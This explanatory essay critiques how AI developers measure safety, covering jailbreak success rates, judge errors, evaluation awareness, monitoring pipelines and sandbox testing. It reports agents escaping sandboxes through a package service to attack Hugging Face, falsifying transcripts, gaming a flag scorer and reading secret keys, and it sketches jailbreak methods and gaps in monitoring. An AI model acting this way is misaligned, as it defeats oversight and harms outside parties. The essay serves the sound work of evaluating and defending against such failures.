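| Looking for a way round other warnings and barriers | 64% | 19% |
| Attacking a planted target during a very hard hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Following improper instructions on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Causing an unintended outcome in workplace software | 18.8% | 3.4% |
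| Attacking outside systems during a simulated hacking task | – | 12% |

If OpenAI had run only the three tests with zero failures, it could have reported any number of runs without a failure. The planted-target test and the last test are especially similar, because both gave the model hard hacking problems and a chance to attack something out of bounds. In OpenAI's test, the out-of-bounds target was a service inside the test's own infrastructure. In the last test, designed by AISI, internet access appeared to have been left on by accident, and Astra attacked simulated open-source projects in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra attacked them in 2 of 500 runs. Another 10,000 runs of OpenAI's test would probably not have revealed this behaviour.

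On 9 September 2026, six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a note that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The note advises readers to weigh such results together with the failures that remain, the model's awareness of being tested and the limits of monitoring. The card says that a zero on the planted-target test is limited evidence about other tasks because the test involved only two planted services.

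An average over scenarios can hide the same variation. The cheating rate from Gray Swan, for example, is a mean over 25 scenarios. A model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, close to the 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. A model that cheats once in 25 runs in every scenario would also score 4%. The first model has a specific weakness that its developer could look for and fix, while the second could cheat in any scenario. Readers need the rate for each scenario to tell the two apart, and they still wouldn't know how either model behaves in a scenario outside the 25.

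### When attack success rates can be compared

Developers often use attack success rates to claim that one model is safer than another. *Comparison requires valid measurement*, by Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft Research, sets out two conditions that together justify such a comparison. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the two rates estimate quantities it makes sense to compare. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate accurately measures its quantity. A doctor who compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would violate the first condition, however many patients were in the trial.

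Chouldechova and colleagues found that kind of mismatch in a well-known comparison of two jailbreak methods on Meta's Llama 2 model. GCG adds a string of odd characters to a request. Generation Exploitation keeps the request unchanged and alters the settings that control the model's random choice of words. The reported success rates were 31% for GCG and 89% for Generation Exploitation, so the second method appears clearly more effective.

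But GCG got one response to each request, while Generation Exploitation got 392 (eight from each of 49 settings) and submitted the most promising one to the judge. If a request has a 1% chance of success on a single try, it has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. Most of the 58-point difference might therefore come from the extra tries. A fairer test would give GCG 392 tries as well.

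To find out how much the settings themselves mattered, Chouldechova and colleagues collected 49 responses to each of 100 requests at each of the 49 settings. The success rate stayed near 20% at almost every setting with one try per request, but with 49 tries it rose as the settings made the model's choices more random. More randomness made some requests less likely to succeed, but it gave many others a small chance of success where they had almost none before, and 49 tries were enough for many of those to succeed.

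They also tried plain repetition on 160 requests from a study of 17 jailbreak methods. They sent each request to Llama 2 unchanged 50 times, with very random sampling, and at least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in the original study had reached 88% on the same model, and most of the others were below 60%. The comparison is approximate because the two studies used different judges, but it suggests that a new jailbreak should have to beat simple repetition before anyone calls it effective.

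A stricter definition of success has the opposite effect. In one contest, Gray Swan logged 64,844 submissions, of which 4,389, or about 6.8%, succeeded, but a submission counted as a success only if it worked in all of several test cases. An attack that works 60% of the time would pass all of three independent test cases only 22% of the time, but would pass at least one of them 94% of the time. The company also counted 606,345 model turns in the contest, and the successes divided by turns give a rate of 0.7%. A reader who compared any of these rates with another contest's without checking the rules could easily rank two models in the wrong order.

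The prompts can also fail to meet the second condition. In the study of 17 jailbreaks, between 31% and 52% of the 160 supposedly harmful requests succeeded on the first try with no jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were harmless, including one asking for an explanation of subscription models on adult websites. They judged that answering the ten requests about political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, be borderline in seven and be clearly acceptable in two. A high success rate on those ten is therefore weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

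### The effect of repeated tries

If each of K independent tries succeeds with probability p, the formula for clean runs gives the chance of at least one success as

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each try has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is about 63%. The average is one success per 100 tries, but some runs of 100 contain two or more, so others contain none.

| Chance per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
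|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Almost 100% |

Small changes in a high score can therefore matter a lot. OpenAI reports that resistance to its own automated prompt injections rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra. This gain of 3.56 percentage points cut the failure rate by a factor of about 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%. For an attacker with 100 independent tries, the chance of at least one success would fall from 98% to 19%. Real attempts are seldom independent or equally likely to succeed, so attacker-budget curves of the kind used in red teaming are better evidence than this calculation when a developer has them.

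Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show that a model can pass a test when each prompt is run once but fail when the prompts are repeated. They sent 50 harmful requests to a small Llama 2 model without any jailbreak. With one response per request, none of their three judging methods counted any successes. With 100 responses per request, at the default randomness of a popular program for running models, one of the methods counted at least one success for half of the requests.

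These results are compatible. If every request had the same chance of success on each try, and half succeeded at least once in 100 tries, that chance would be about 0.7%. A single pass through 50 requests would then produce no successes 71% of the time. Llama 2 is an old model, and some of its answers were incoherent, so the 50% does not describe current systems. But the arithmetic applies to any model, and a developer who reports one response per prompt has shown little about what happens when users retry.

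Ordinary users who depend on a model often need to know how reliably it succeeds. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated runs and variants.

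Much of that drop follows from requiring several correct answers in a row. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get four answers right in a row about 89% of the time. The five models also got at least one answer right in every family, so they apparently had the necessary ability but their performance was inconsistent. The lower figure is more useful to somebody automating a task, because the same model would complete 20 independent steps without an error only 54% of the time.

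The exam covers elementary reasoning and perception, not safety. Its rates do not describe ordinary questions, because each family was built from a question that at least one model on a panel had got wrong at least once in four tries. But the problem Kelly and colleagues identify also applies to safety evaluations. A model can have a nearly perfect single-try score and still fail regularly in repeated use.

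### Errors by the judge

A judge, whether a person or a program, can make two kinds of mistake. It can miss a harmful response, and it can flag a harmless one. Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula for the rate that a test will report on average:

reported rate = (true rate × share of harmful responses flagged) + ((1 − true rate) × share of harmless responses flagged)

Suppose two systems both give harmful responses half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly. For system A, the judge flags 76% of the harmful responses and 16% of the harmless ones, so the reported rate is 0.5 × 76% + 0.5 × 16%, or 46%. For system B, it flags 90% of the harmful responses and 30% of the harmless ones, so the reported rate is 60%. System A appears 14 points safer, even though the two systems are equally safe and the judge is equally accurate on both.

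Judges treat systems differently in practice. One study found success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge. The order reversed with ChatGPT as the judge, to 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

False alarms matter more as failures become rarer. A judge that catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones gives a measured failure rate of about 2.9% when the true rate is 1%. If the developer then cuts the true rate to 0.1%, the measured rate falls only to 2.1%, and nearly all of the remaining flags are mistakes. Running more prompts would make the 2.1% more precise but no closer to the true rate.

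A developer who knows the judge's error rates can solve the formula for the true rate:

true rate = (reported rate − share of harmless responses flagged) ÷ (share of harmful responses flagged − share of harmless responses flagged)

For the first model this gives (2.88% − 2%) ÷ (90% − 2%), or 1%. But the result is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If that rate could be anywhere from 1.5% to 2.5%, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.4% to 1.6%. Measuring a 2% false-alarm rate to within half a percentage point takes roughly 3,000 harmless responses, carefully labelled by people. A developer with a large set of prompts and an untested judge would usually gain more from that labelling than from another 100,000 prompts.

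Repeated tries also increase false alarms. If a model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its responses at random, then over 100 tries per prompt the judge will report at least one success for 63% of prompts. In the Llama 2 experiment, a judge that counted any response without a standard refusal phrase as a success gave a success rate of 100% over 100 tries, twice the rate from the stricter judge.

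Nguyen and colleagues found an even larger gap when they ran eight jailbreak methods against three small models. One method translates the request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic, and translates the answer back. The table shows this method's success across 150 combinations of request and model.

| Judge | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 144 | 96.0% |
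| Classifier trained on human preferences | 94 | 62.7% |
| Language model scoring how specific and convincing the answer is | 4 | 2.7% |

This method ranked first of the eight with the first two judges and last with the third. The researchers read 50 of one model's final responses and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Those 31 contain no refusal, but they would not help anyone do harm.

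No judge was always the strictest. For a method that hides the request inside layers of fiction, the classifier found no successes, while the language model found 56 in 150. Without careful human labels for every response, nobody can say which judge was more accurate overall. The study does show that a success rate means little unless the developer says how the judge works and how often it agrees with people on responses from the model being tested.

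### Neuron coverage

Code coverage is useless for a neural network. The program mostly multiplies and adds numbers, and it runs the same lines whether a user requests a recipe or a weapon, so one prompt can bring coverage close to 100%. Prompts differ in how they activate the network's neurons, the small units that each combine many inputs into one number.

In 2017 Kexin Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage in *DeepXplore*, a paper on testing image classifiers and similar networks. A neuron counts as covered if at least one test input pushes its output above a chosen threshold. Suppose a network has four neurons and the threshold is 0.5. If the first input gives outputs of 0.9, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, and the second gives 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, together they cover three of the four neurons, so coverage is 75%. In Pei's experiments, a handful of inputs ran all the code but activated at most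 about a third of the neurons. Researchers soon proposed finer versions of the measure. One divides each neuron's normal output range into many sections and counts how many the tests reach.

The studies that compared coverage with faults were mostly discouraging. In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), Zenan Li and colleagues argued that the new methods found faults because they searched for adversarial inputs (inputs altered to fool the network), and that coverage itself probably contributed little. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the idea more directly by modifying standard attack algorithms to try to raise neuron coverage as well. The resulting test suites had higher coverage but detected fewer defects. Their inputs also looked less natural and pushed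 the network towards particular answers.

Another 2020 study, by Shenao Yan and colleagues, found that coverage-guided generators uncovered fewer defects than generators that calculate which input change is most likely to cause an error. Zhou Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2022 with a larger network and more detailed images, and reached the same conclusion.

One plausible reason the analogy with code fails is that a network's mistakes usually depend on how thousands of neurons act together. Tests could activate every neuron at some point without producing the combination a jailbreak relies on. An uncovered line of code is a definite gap, because tests cannot reveal a bug in a line they never run, but a neuron that stays below the threshold still contributes to the network's answer.

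Shide Zhou and colleagues applied several of these measures to language models in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (2025). Jailbreak prompts produced noticeably different patterns of activity from ordinary ones, so the researchers could use these patterns to detect jailbreaks and choose which test prompts to run first. A fuzzer uses coverage in a similar way when it uses new branches to choose its next input. But distinguishing known jailbreaks from ordinary prompts is a different task from estimating how many unknown jailbreaks remain. Nobody has shown that a language model tested to 90% neuron coverage has fewer unknown jailbreaks than one tested to 60%.

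### Coverage of a list of risks

The usual substitute for code coverage is a list of topics, risks or situations. Gray Swan, for example, has nine risk areas, and OpenAI increased the number of misbehaviour categories it tracks in its coding traffic from six to 11.

Such lists become unmanageable when the entries interact. Anthropic's 16 policy areas and seven languages make 112 combinations. Adding 30 known jailbreak techniques makes 3,360, and testing each in a short, a medium and a long conversation makes 10,080. A developer could run one prompt for each combination and truthfully report 10,080 prompts and complete coverage. But at the usual 95% confidence level, one trial without a failure rules out only failure rates above 95%, so the developer would learn almost nothing about any single combination.

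Software testers often reduce this burden by covering every pair of values instead of every full combination. Here that would take at least 480 prompts, because each of the 30 techniques must be paired with each of the 16 areas. This is a sensible way to look for failures that depend on two factors, such as one technique in one policy area, but it can easily miss a failure that requires a particular technique, topic and language together.

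A list can also look complete when some of its entries contain little. The political activities category had ten prompts, but only one was clearly against the rules. Kelly and colleagues are unusually open about this. They planned 23 categories of question, and their table still lists analogical reasoning, with zero questions.

The hardest problem is what the list of scenarios leaves out. OpenAI built its planted-target test after an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which earlier OpenAI models misbehaved while working on difficult hacking problems. AISI based its test on recent cases of models attacking real open-source projects. Both tests are valuable because they came from real events, but a list written a year earlier would probably have included neither, and a developer could still have reported covering everything on it. A reader can check when a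 developer last added a scenario and whether an incident or a tester's own initiative prompted it. If testers keep finding serious failures whenever they add a new kind of scenario, the list is probably far from complete.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises or suspects that it is being tested. If it then behaves better, the results will look too favourable. Adding similar prompts does not help, because the model will recognise those as tests too.

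Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of test prompts. The measured rate will be about 0.5%. The margin of error is about 0.4 percentage points with 1,000 prompts and about 0.04 with 100,000. The larger test would make a reader more confident in the measured rate, even though it is only about a tenth of the true rate.

The usual way to measure awareness is to look for signs of it in the model's written reasoning. The Astra card gives results from two settings. The reasoning-effort settings in the table control how much the model thinks before acting.

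| Setting | Model | Share of runs with signs of awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's deception tests, very high effort | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| Apollo's deception tests, very high effort | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
| Apollo's deception tests, maximum effort | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% |
| OpenAI's simulated coding tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| OpenAI's simulated coding tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| Original coding traffic | Several models | 0.76% |

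Apollo ran one scenario 10,000 times, but still concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction, because awareness of being tested was so common and the testing lasted only three days. The 0.76% for original traffic is a useful reference point because the models' reasoning showed signs of this awareness even though they were doing real work. Some of the awareness in tests may be equally mistaken.

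These figures could understate the problem, because a model may recognise a test without writing that down. They could also overstate it, because a model may mention a possible test and behave no differently.

Awareness can even make a model look worse than it is. In AISI's hacking simulation, Astra often considered that the environment might be fake, and sometimes correctly pointed out inaccuracies in it. If Astra attacks outside systems only when it recognizes that they are simulated, the 12% would overstate the danger in real use. AISI is cautious about this explanation because, in earlier real incidents, other developers' models had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before exceeding their permitted limits. AISI was still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI published the card.

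### The simulation on 54,000 tasks

One way to make a model less likely to notice that it is being tested is to build the test from real work. For its largest alignment test, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex. It kept the earlier part of each conversation and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produce a new final turn, during which they could use tools. A separate language model simulated the tools' outputs and could run code in a reconstructed copy of the workspace. An automated monitor graded any misbehaviour from 0 to 4.

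The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's turns at severity 3 or above (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%). Severity 3 means behavior that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. In one case, a user asked Astra to look into duplicate notifications, and it extracted a service's secret key and used it to read Slack messages. Less severe flags were far more common, appearing in 13.62% of Astra's tasks and 19.46% of Sol's.

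The test had to be large because serious misbehaviour is rare. With 1,000 tasks, OpenAI would have expected about one serious flag for Sol and fewer than one for Astra, too few to compare them. The actual test used 54,218 tasks, enough that the 53% fall is unlikely to be due to chance. If the flags are roughly independent, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 30% to 69%. Doubling the number of tasks would narrow it only to about 38% to 65%, so sampling error is no longer the main uncertainty.

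Awareness is a more serious concern, but the card's figures limit how much of the fall it can explain. OpenAI repeated the comparison using only tasks in which neither model's reasoning showed signs of awareness, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. Astra showed such signs in 9.6% of its runs, or about 5,200 tasks. For good behaviour in those tasks to account for all 39 missing flags, Astra would have to misbehave seriously in about 0.75% of them in real use, more than five times Sol's average rate. That is possible if the tasks that arouse suspicion are also the riskiest, but it seems unlikely. Awareness that Astra did not express could still explain the fall.

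OpenAI puts more weight on a different check of realism. It showed GPT-5.6 Sol the original version of a task beside the version with Astra's new turn and asked which was real. Sol chose the simulated version 42.6% of the time, and the expected rate would be 50% if the two were indistinguishable. The simulation is realistic to that judge, though not perfect.

The monitor's sensitivity is harder to settle. It relied on the models' written reasoning, and Astra is less likely to put incriminating information there. If the two models misbehaved equally often, the monitor would have to be only 47% as good at catching Astra as at catching Sol to produce 34 flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. OpenAI's other tests suggest that many highly destructive actions would be obvious even without the written reasoning, so a gap that large is less likely for the worst cases, but it is quite possible for subtler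 misbehaviour.

Although flags fell overall, the monitor flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials. A company that gives an agent access to its passwords and keys might care more about that category than about the total. The simulation also replaced only the last turn of each conversation, so it is weak evidence about what Astra does when it carries out a whole long task itself, where an early mistake can lead to later ones.

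## Testing the software around the model

OpenAI's comparison on 54,218 tasks depended on software that rebuilt the workspaces, passed the transcripts to the monitor and counted the flags. People or coding agents write this kind of software, and it has defects like any other program. Some defects can invalidate the evidence for a claim about the model, even if the model behaves exactly as the developer says.

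| Software | What it does | A defect that would undo a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Confines the model's actions to an isolated computer | A supposedly harmless test reaches real systems |
| Filter | Blocks harmful requests and answers | Some traffic never passes through it |
| Monitoring pipeline | Collects transcripts and sends them to a judge | Lost transcripts look like good behaviour |
| Shutdown control | Stops a run | Someone gives the order and the run continues |
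| Evaluation code | Sets the tasks, runs the model and scores it | The score reflects a wrong setting |

Suppose a monitoring pipeline silently drops the longest 2% of transcripts because they exceed a size limit, and those transcripts contain half of all serious misbehaviour. The measured rate will be about half the true one. Running more tasks won't help, because the pipeline will drop the longest transcripts from those too. The example is invented, but OpenAI found that its models were more likely to probe their sandbox the longer they worked on a hacking test.

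### Error handling

Safety tooling matters most when something else has gone wrong, and tests often leave out those conditions. This function is supposed to stop an AI agent's run if a monitor flags it:

```
def check(run):
    try:
        if monitor.flags(run):
            stop(run)
    except ConnectionError:
        log("monitor unavailable")
```

If the monitor doesn't respond, the function logs the failure and the run continues unmonitored. The same happens if the monitor flags the run but `stop` loses its connection, and the log then attributes the failure to the wrong component. Engineers call this failing open. A control that fails closed would halt the run whenever it couldn't confirm that the monitor was working.

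Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, showed how much damage such code can do. They studied 198 randomly selected, user-reported failures in five systems that store or process data across many machines: Cassandra, HBase, the Hadoop file system, Hadoop MapReduce and Redis. All five were designed to keep working when individual components failed. Forty-eight of the failures were catastrophic, meaning that most or all users lost service or data.

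In 92% of the catastrophic failures, the software detected a non-fatal error and then handled it incorrectly. Simple tests of the error-handling code would have exposed the fault in 58% of the catastrophic failures. Some faults were very basic, such as a handler that only wrote to a log, as in `check`.

A tester can test the handler without reproducing the events that led to a failure, which often involved several unusual inputs in a particular order. For `check`, a programmer can replace the monitor with a dummy that always raises a connection error and then see whether the run stops. Almost all the failures that Yuan and colleagues studied needed no more than three machines to reproduce, so a small test cluster would usually have been enough.

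The study is best used as a guide to where a reviewer should look first. The 92% is not the probability that an error handler is faulty, because errors the software handled well never became failure reports. The five systems are also not AI tooling.

Tests can have high code coverage and still miss this code. If a sandbox has 10,000 lines and 500 of them handle errors, tests can reach 95% coverage without running any error handler. An ordinary fuzzer may not reach the handlers either, because it changes the program's input but does not cut the network connection. A reviewer can ask for the coverage of the error handlers alone, and for tests that trigger each error and check that the system ends up in a safe state.

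### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of several models with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must break into a program and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The company had switched off many of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, so the safety of the test depended heavily on the sandbox.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents reached the internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in a shared service that supplied software packages to the sandboxes. Over the following days they broke into Hugging Face's systems and obtained some private data. An unreleased research model drove most of the attack, though agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

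Two investigators from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research went to OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

The assumption that the sandbox was isolated turned out to be false. OpenAI says it had "tested and validated" the sandbox but doesn't say how many tests it ran. Even a large number might not have meant much. The network controls blocked one agent's attempt to connect to the internet directly, so thousands of tests of that rule could have passed. But the agents got out through a service the sandbox was allowed to use, and tests could have caught this only if someone had thought to check whether that service could pass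 traffic on.

The scale of the evaluation made a small weakness more serious. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If each of 30,000 agents had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 95%. In this case the agents also shared what they found, so one agent's success could help hundreds of others.

OpenAI had several warnings. A team inside the company noticed unauthorised communication and internet access in late May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, but the on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. After an outage on 4 July, responders found that agents had taken control of the package service. They removed the access they knew about, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI's next alert came on 19 July, three days after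 Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in.

OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' chains of thought. They covered many of its largest training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these evaluations, where the agents escaped. A count of monitored runs would therefore have measured how widely OpenAI used the monitors without revealing this gap.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI had used its investigation of the incident to make the monitor better at finding the behaviour involved, so the result is much weaker evidence that the monitor would catch a different kind of escape.

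The reliability of the records is also uncertain. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated to make it look as if they had run different commands. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Both statements could be true if those logs are separate from the records METR received. A reviewer should check whether they are, because a monitor that relies on falsified records can miss misbehaviour however many transcripts it checks.

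METR's investigation did not cover OpenAI's planned fixes, so it is not an independent check on them. The investigators spent six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts. They describe these agents as often unreliable.

### Failures of configuration and shutdown

OpenAI strengthened its security after July, but on 20 September another agent got online from a training sandbox. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that the agent got past incomplete network filters and queried a chatbot outside the company. Monitoring raised an alert about 12 minutes after the first successful query, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it manually about two and a half hours after the alert.

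The assumptions about isolation and automatic shutdown both failed here. Detection worked much better than in July, at least for the activity that triggered the alert. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), which appears to be machine-written, adds that a later review found similar attempts that monitoring had not flagged. If so, the 12-minute figure covers only the activity that the monitor caught.

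Other incidents began with simple configuration mistakes. In an account of outside cyber evaluations, OpenAI says that the testing company Irregular told models they had no internet access when they did. In one test, the fictional target's name happened to match a real domain. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), Meta disclosed that one of its models hacked a third party's system after an outside tester misconfigured the environment.

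Anthropic has reported agents that escaped sandboxes to cheat on tasks, according to METR, as cited by The Decoder. METR has also documented dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies, and wants developers to log such incidents systematically. Reviewers could use past incidents in such a log to see which assumptions a new test should check.

| Incident | Assumption that failed |
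|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Isolation: the package service would not provide a way out |
| OpenAI, September | Isolation: the network filter had no gaps |
| OpenAI, September | Shutdown: the run would stop automatically |
| Irregular, testing OpenAI models | Configuration: the environment was offline |
| Outside tester, testing a Meta model | Configuration: the model could not reach outside systems |

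Large published counts from 2026, such as OpenAI's 54,000 simulated tasks and Anthropic's 1,000 hours of bounty work, come from tests of how models behaved or how well safeguards resisted misuse. None of that work tested these assumptions.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the new model went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases in a test based on the July incident, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards. This headline result also gives no evidence about whether the sandbox would hold if Astra tried to break out.

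OpenAI also found that its production software and instructions can make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. As a rough illustration, a hundredfold reduction would turn 1,200 offending agents into 12. The sandbox would still have to contain those 12, because a single agent started the main message board in July.

### What the developers changed

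After July, OpenAI removed the package service from its research sandboxes and began running high-risk code inside virtual machines, with separate network controls on the sandbox and the surrounding cluster. It required chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation. Kahn (2026) notes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the upgrades made after July proved insufficient in September.

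The company then paused work on its most capable models, moved frontier training to an offline environment and had its strongest models attack the new containment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* groups the models' findings under three headings: escaping hardened virtual machines, finding new paths to the internet and communicating between isolated tasks.

These findings are more useful than a total of red-teaming hours because they show that the method can find serious defects in containment. They are also a reason for caution, because the defects affect the same kinds of barrier that failed in July.

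Forkast reports that OpenAI added two independent blocking controls after September, either of which would have kept the agent offline. Two controls give more protection than one, but they can fail together if they share a configuration file or rely on the same service. A tester can check for this by disabling each control in turn and confirming that the other still blocks the connection.

Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic built a system that scans a model's actions and automatically ends a task if the model appears to be trying to escape or exploit its test environment. The company also cut off most outbound internet traffic and moved about 150 product engineers to security work. The number of engineers measures effort. To judge the system, a reader would need to know what share of real escape attempts it catches.

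Configuration mistakes are easier to guard against. Before each evaluation, a small program could try to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox and block the run if it succeeds. This check could have caught a mistake like Irregular's, but not the flaws in the package service, because direct connections were already blocked in that case.

### Faults in evaluation code

Mistakes in evaluation software can also change published results even when nothing escapes. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra scores that came from misconfigured HealthBench runs. Adding questions would not have fixed those scores, because the new questions would have run with the same settings. If a model scores 60% on 5,000 questions, the margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points, but a setting that cuts its answers short could lower the score by ten points.

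ExploitGym had two weaknesses that could push scores in opposite directions. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible, and 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. METR understands that OpenAI's scorer checked whether an agent had the right flag but not how the agent got it. Within hours, agents worked out how to generate valid flags, so they could have passed without the hacking the test was meant to measure.

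If a model legitimately solves 600 of 898 tasks and cheats on another 100, the scorer reports 78% (700 of 898), although the legitimate score is 67%. But if the 198 unsolved tasks are all impossible, the model legitimately solved 600 of the 700 possible tasks, or 86%. The reported 78% therefore overstates the model's legitimate score on the full set, but would understate how well it hacks hackable targets.

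These weaknesses also contributed to the containment failure. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. Many agents wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag, so they kept looking for ways to fool it and attacked Hugging Face partly to learn how the scorer worked.

A developer can test evaluation code by giving it answers with known scores. For a hacking task, a working solution should pass, while an empty answer and a flag obtained by cheating should fail. If nobody can produce a working solution, the developer should mark the task as possibly impossible and report results with and without it.

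### Timing a shutdown

A count of passing tests is a poor guide to whether a developer can stop a model in an emergency. It is more useful to measure how long the whole process takes:

time exposed = time to detect + time to decide + time to stop

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks research workloads and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. That figure excludes the time before the decision, but in September the main problem was the delay after it. If staff had decided to stop the run when they acknowledged the alert and the new system had worked as described, the agent would have been online for about 16 minutes instead of more than two and a half hours.

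Most of the delay in July was in detection. The alert that led OpenAI to stop the evaluations came eleven days after the agents returned to the internet, so a faster stop would have made almost no difference. The problem on 27 June was that the staff who saw the alert chose not to stop the run.

In its August report, OpenAI set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes after monitoring flags concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, responders then have up to 30 minutes to show that the alert is false, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The two periods could total an hour, and the 35 seconds would add only about 1%. Fast agents can do a lot in an hour. In July, more than 50 of them joined the message board and sent over a thousand messages within a few hours of the first one.

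OpenAI later relied less on human decisions for one kind of incident. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reports that by November a job would stop automatically if monitoring detected that a model had reached the internet. This kind of control failed in September, so the automatic stop needs rehearsal as much as Control Room does.

A timed drill tests the alert, the staff, their permissions and the shutdown command together. A developer could have 5,000 passing tests of the shutdown command alone and still fail to stop a run because the command never reaches it. If a developer reports a shutdown time such as 35 seconds, a reviewer should ask how many drills support it, whether it is the average or the slowest result, and whether staff knew a drill was coming.

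The arithmetic for clean runs also applies to drills. If 20 independent drills all finish within 35 seconds, the 95% upper bound on the share of stops that would take longer is still 13.9%. This result is modest, but it concerns the event that matters, provided the drills resemble real emergencies.

The 35-second figure also applies only to OpenAI's research infrastructure. Stan relays a Bloomberg report that large models run across many data centres, some of which a company may not control, so stopping a widely deployed model could be much harder. In September, California's governor ordered officials to work towards a kill switch for frontier models and to test it regularly.

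According to OpenAI, Control Room can survive the failure of other systems, and models will stop producing output if Control Room crashes. Drills should test both claims. For example, testers could shut down Control Room without warning during an ordinary training run and time how long the model keeps producing output.

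## Estimating what the testing missed, with a full worked review

Testers can grade a shutdown drill because they create the emergency and know when the model should stop. In most testing, they don't know the right answers in advance, but a team can still estimate what it missed. It can plant flaws and count how many it catches, attack a system that others have already broken, compare its findings with another team's, or count the failures that appear after release.

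### Planting known flaws

Defect seeding measures detection with flaws that somebody has inserted on purpose. Suppose an engineer plants 50 flaws in a sandbox and gives it to testers who don't know where they are. The testers find 40 of the planted flaws and 12 genuine ones. They caught 80% of the planted flaws, and if they caught the same share of the genuine ones, then

genuine flaws in all = 12 ÷ 0.8 = 15

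and three remain undiscovered.

With numbers this small, the estimate is rough. *Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content* (Duran and Wiorkowski, 1981) credits the method to Mills and shows how to calculate confidence limits for it. In this example the 95% upper limit is 20 genuine flaws, so the testers may have missed as many as eight.

That limit assumes that planted and genuine flaws are equally easy to find. If the genuine ones are harder and the testers catch only 40% of them, there are 30 in all and 18 remain. You can't tell this from the counts alone. The planted flaws may also be of the wrong kind, as with mutation scores, because altering existing lines rarely imitates a missing step like the one in `may_write`. Old bugs from the project's own history are usually better seeds than invented ones because they show the kinds of mistakes its programmers make.

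*Gauging Software Readiness With Defect Tracking* (McConnell, 1997) recommends planting flaws that cover all the program's functions and range from cosmetic errors to crashes. Each should consist of one or two added lines, so that developers can remove it safely. Teams sometimes forget to remove the flaws, or introduce new errors while removing them. A forgotten flaw in a sandbox could let an agent escape, so it is safer to plant flaws in a copy that will never be deployed.

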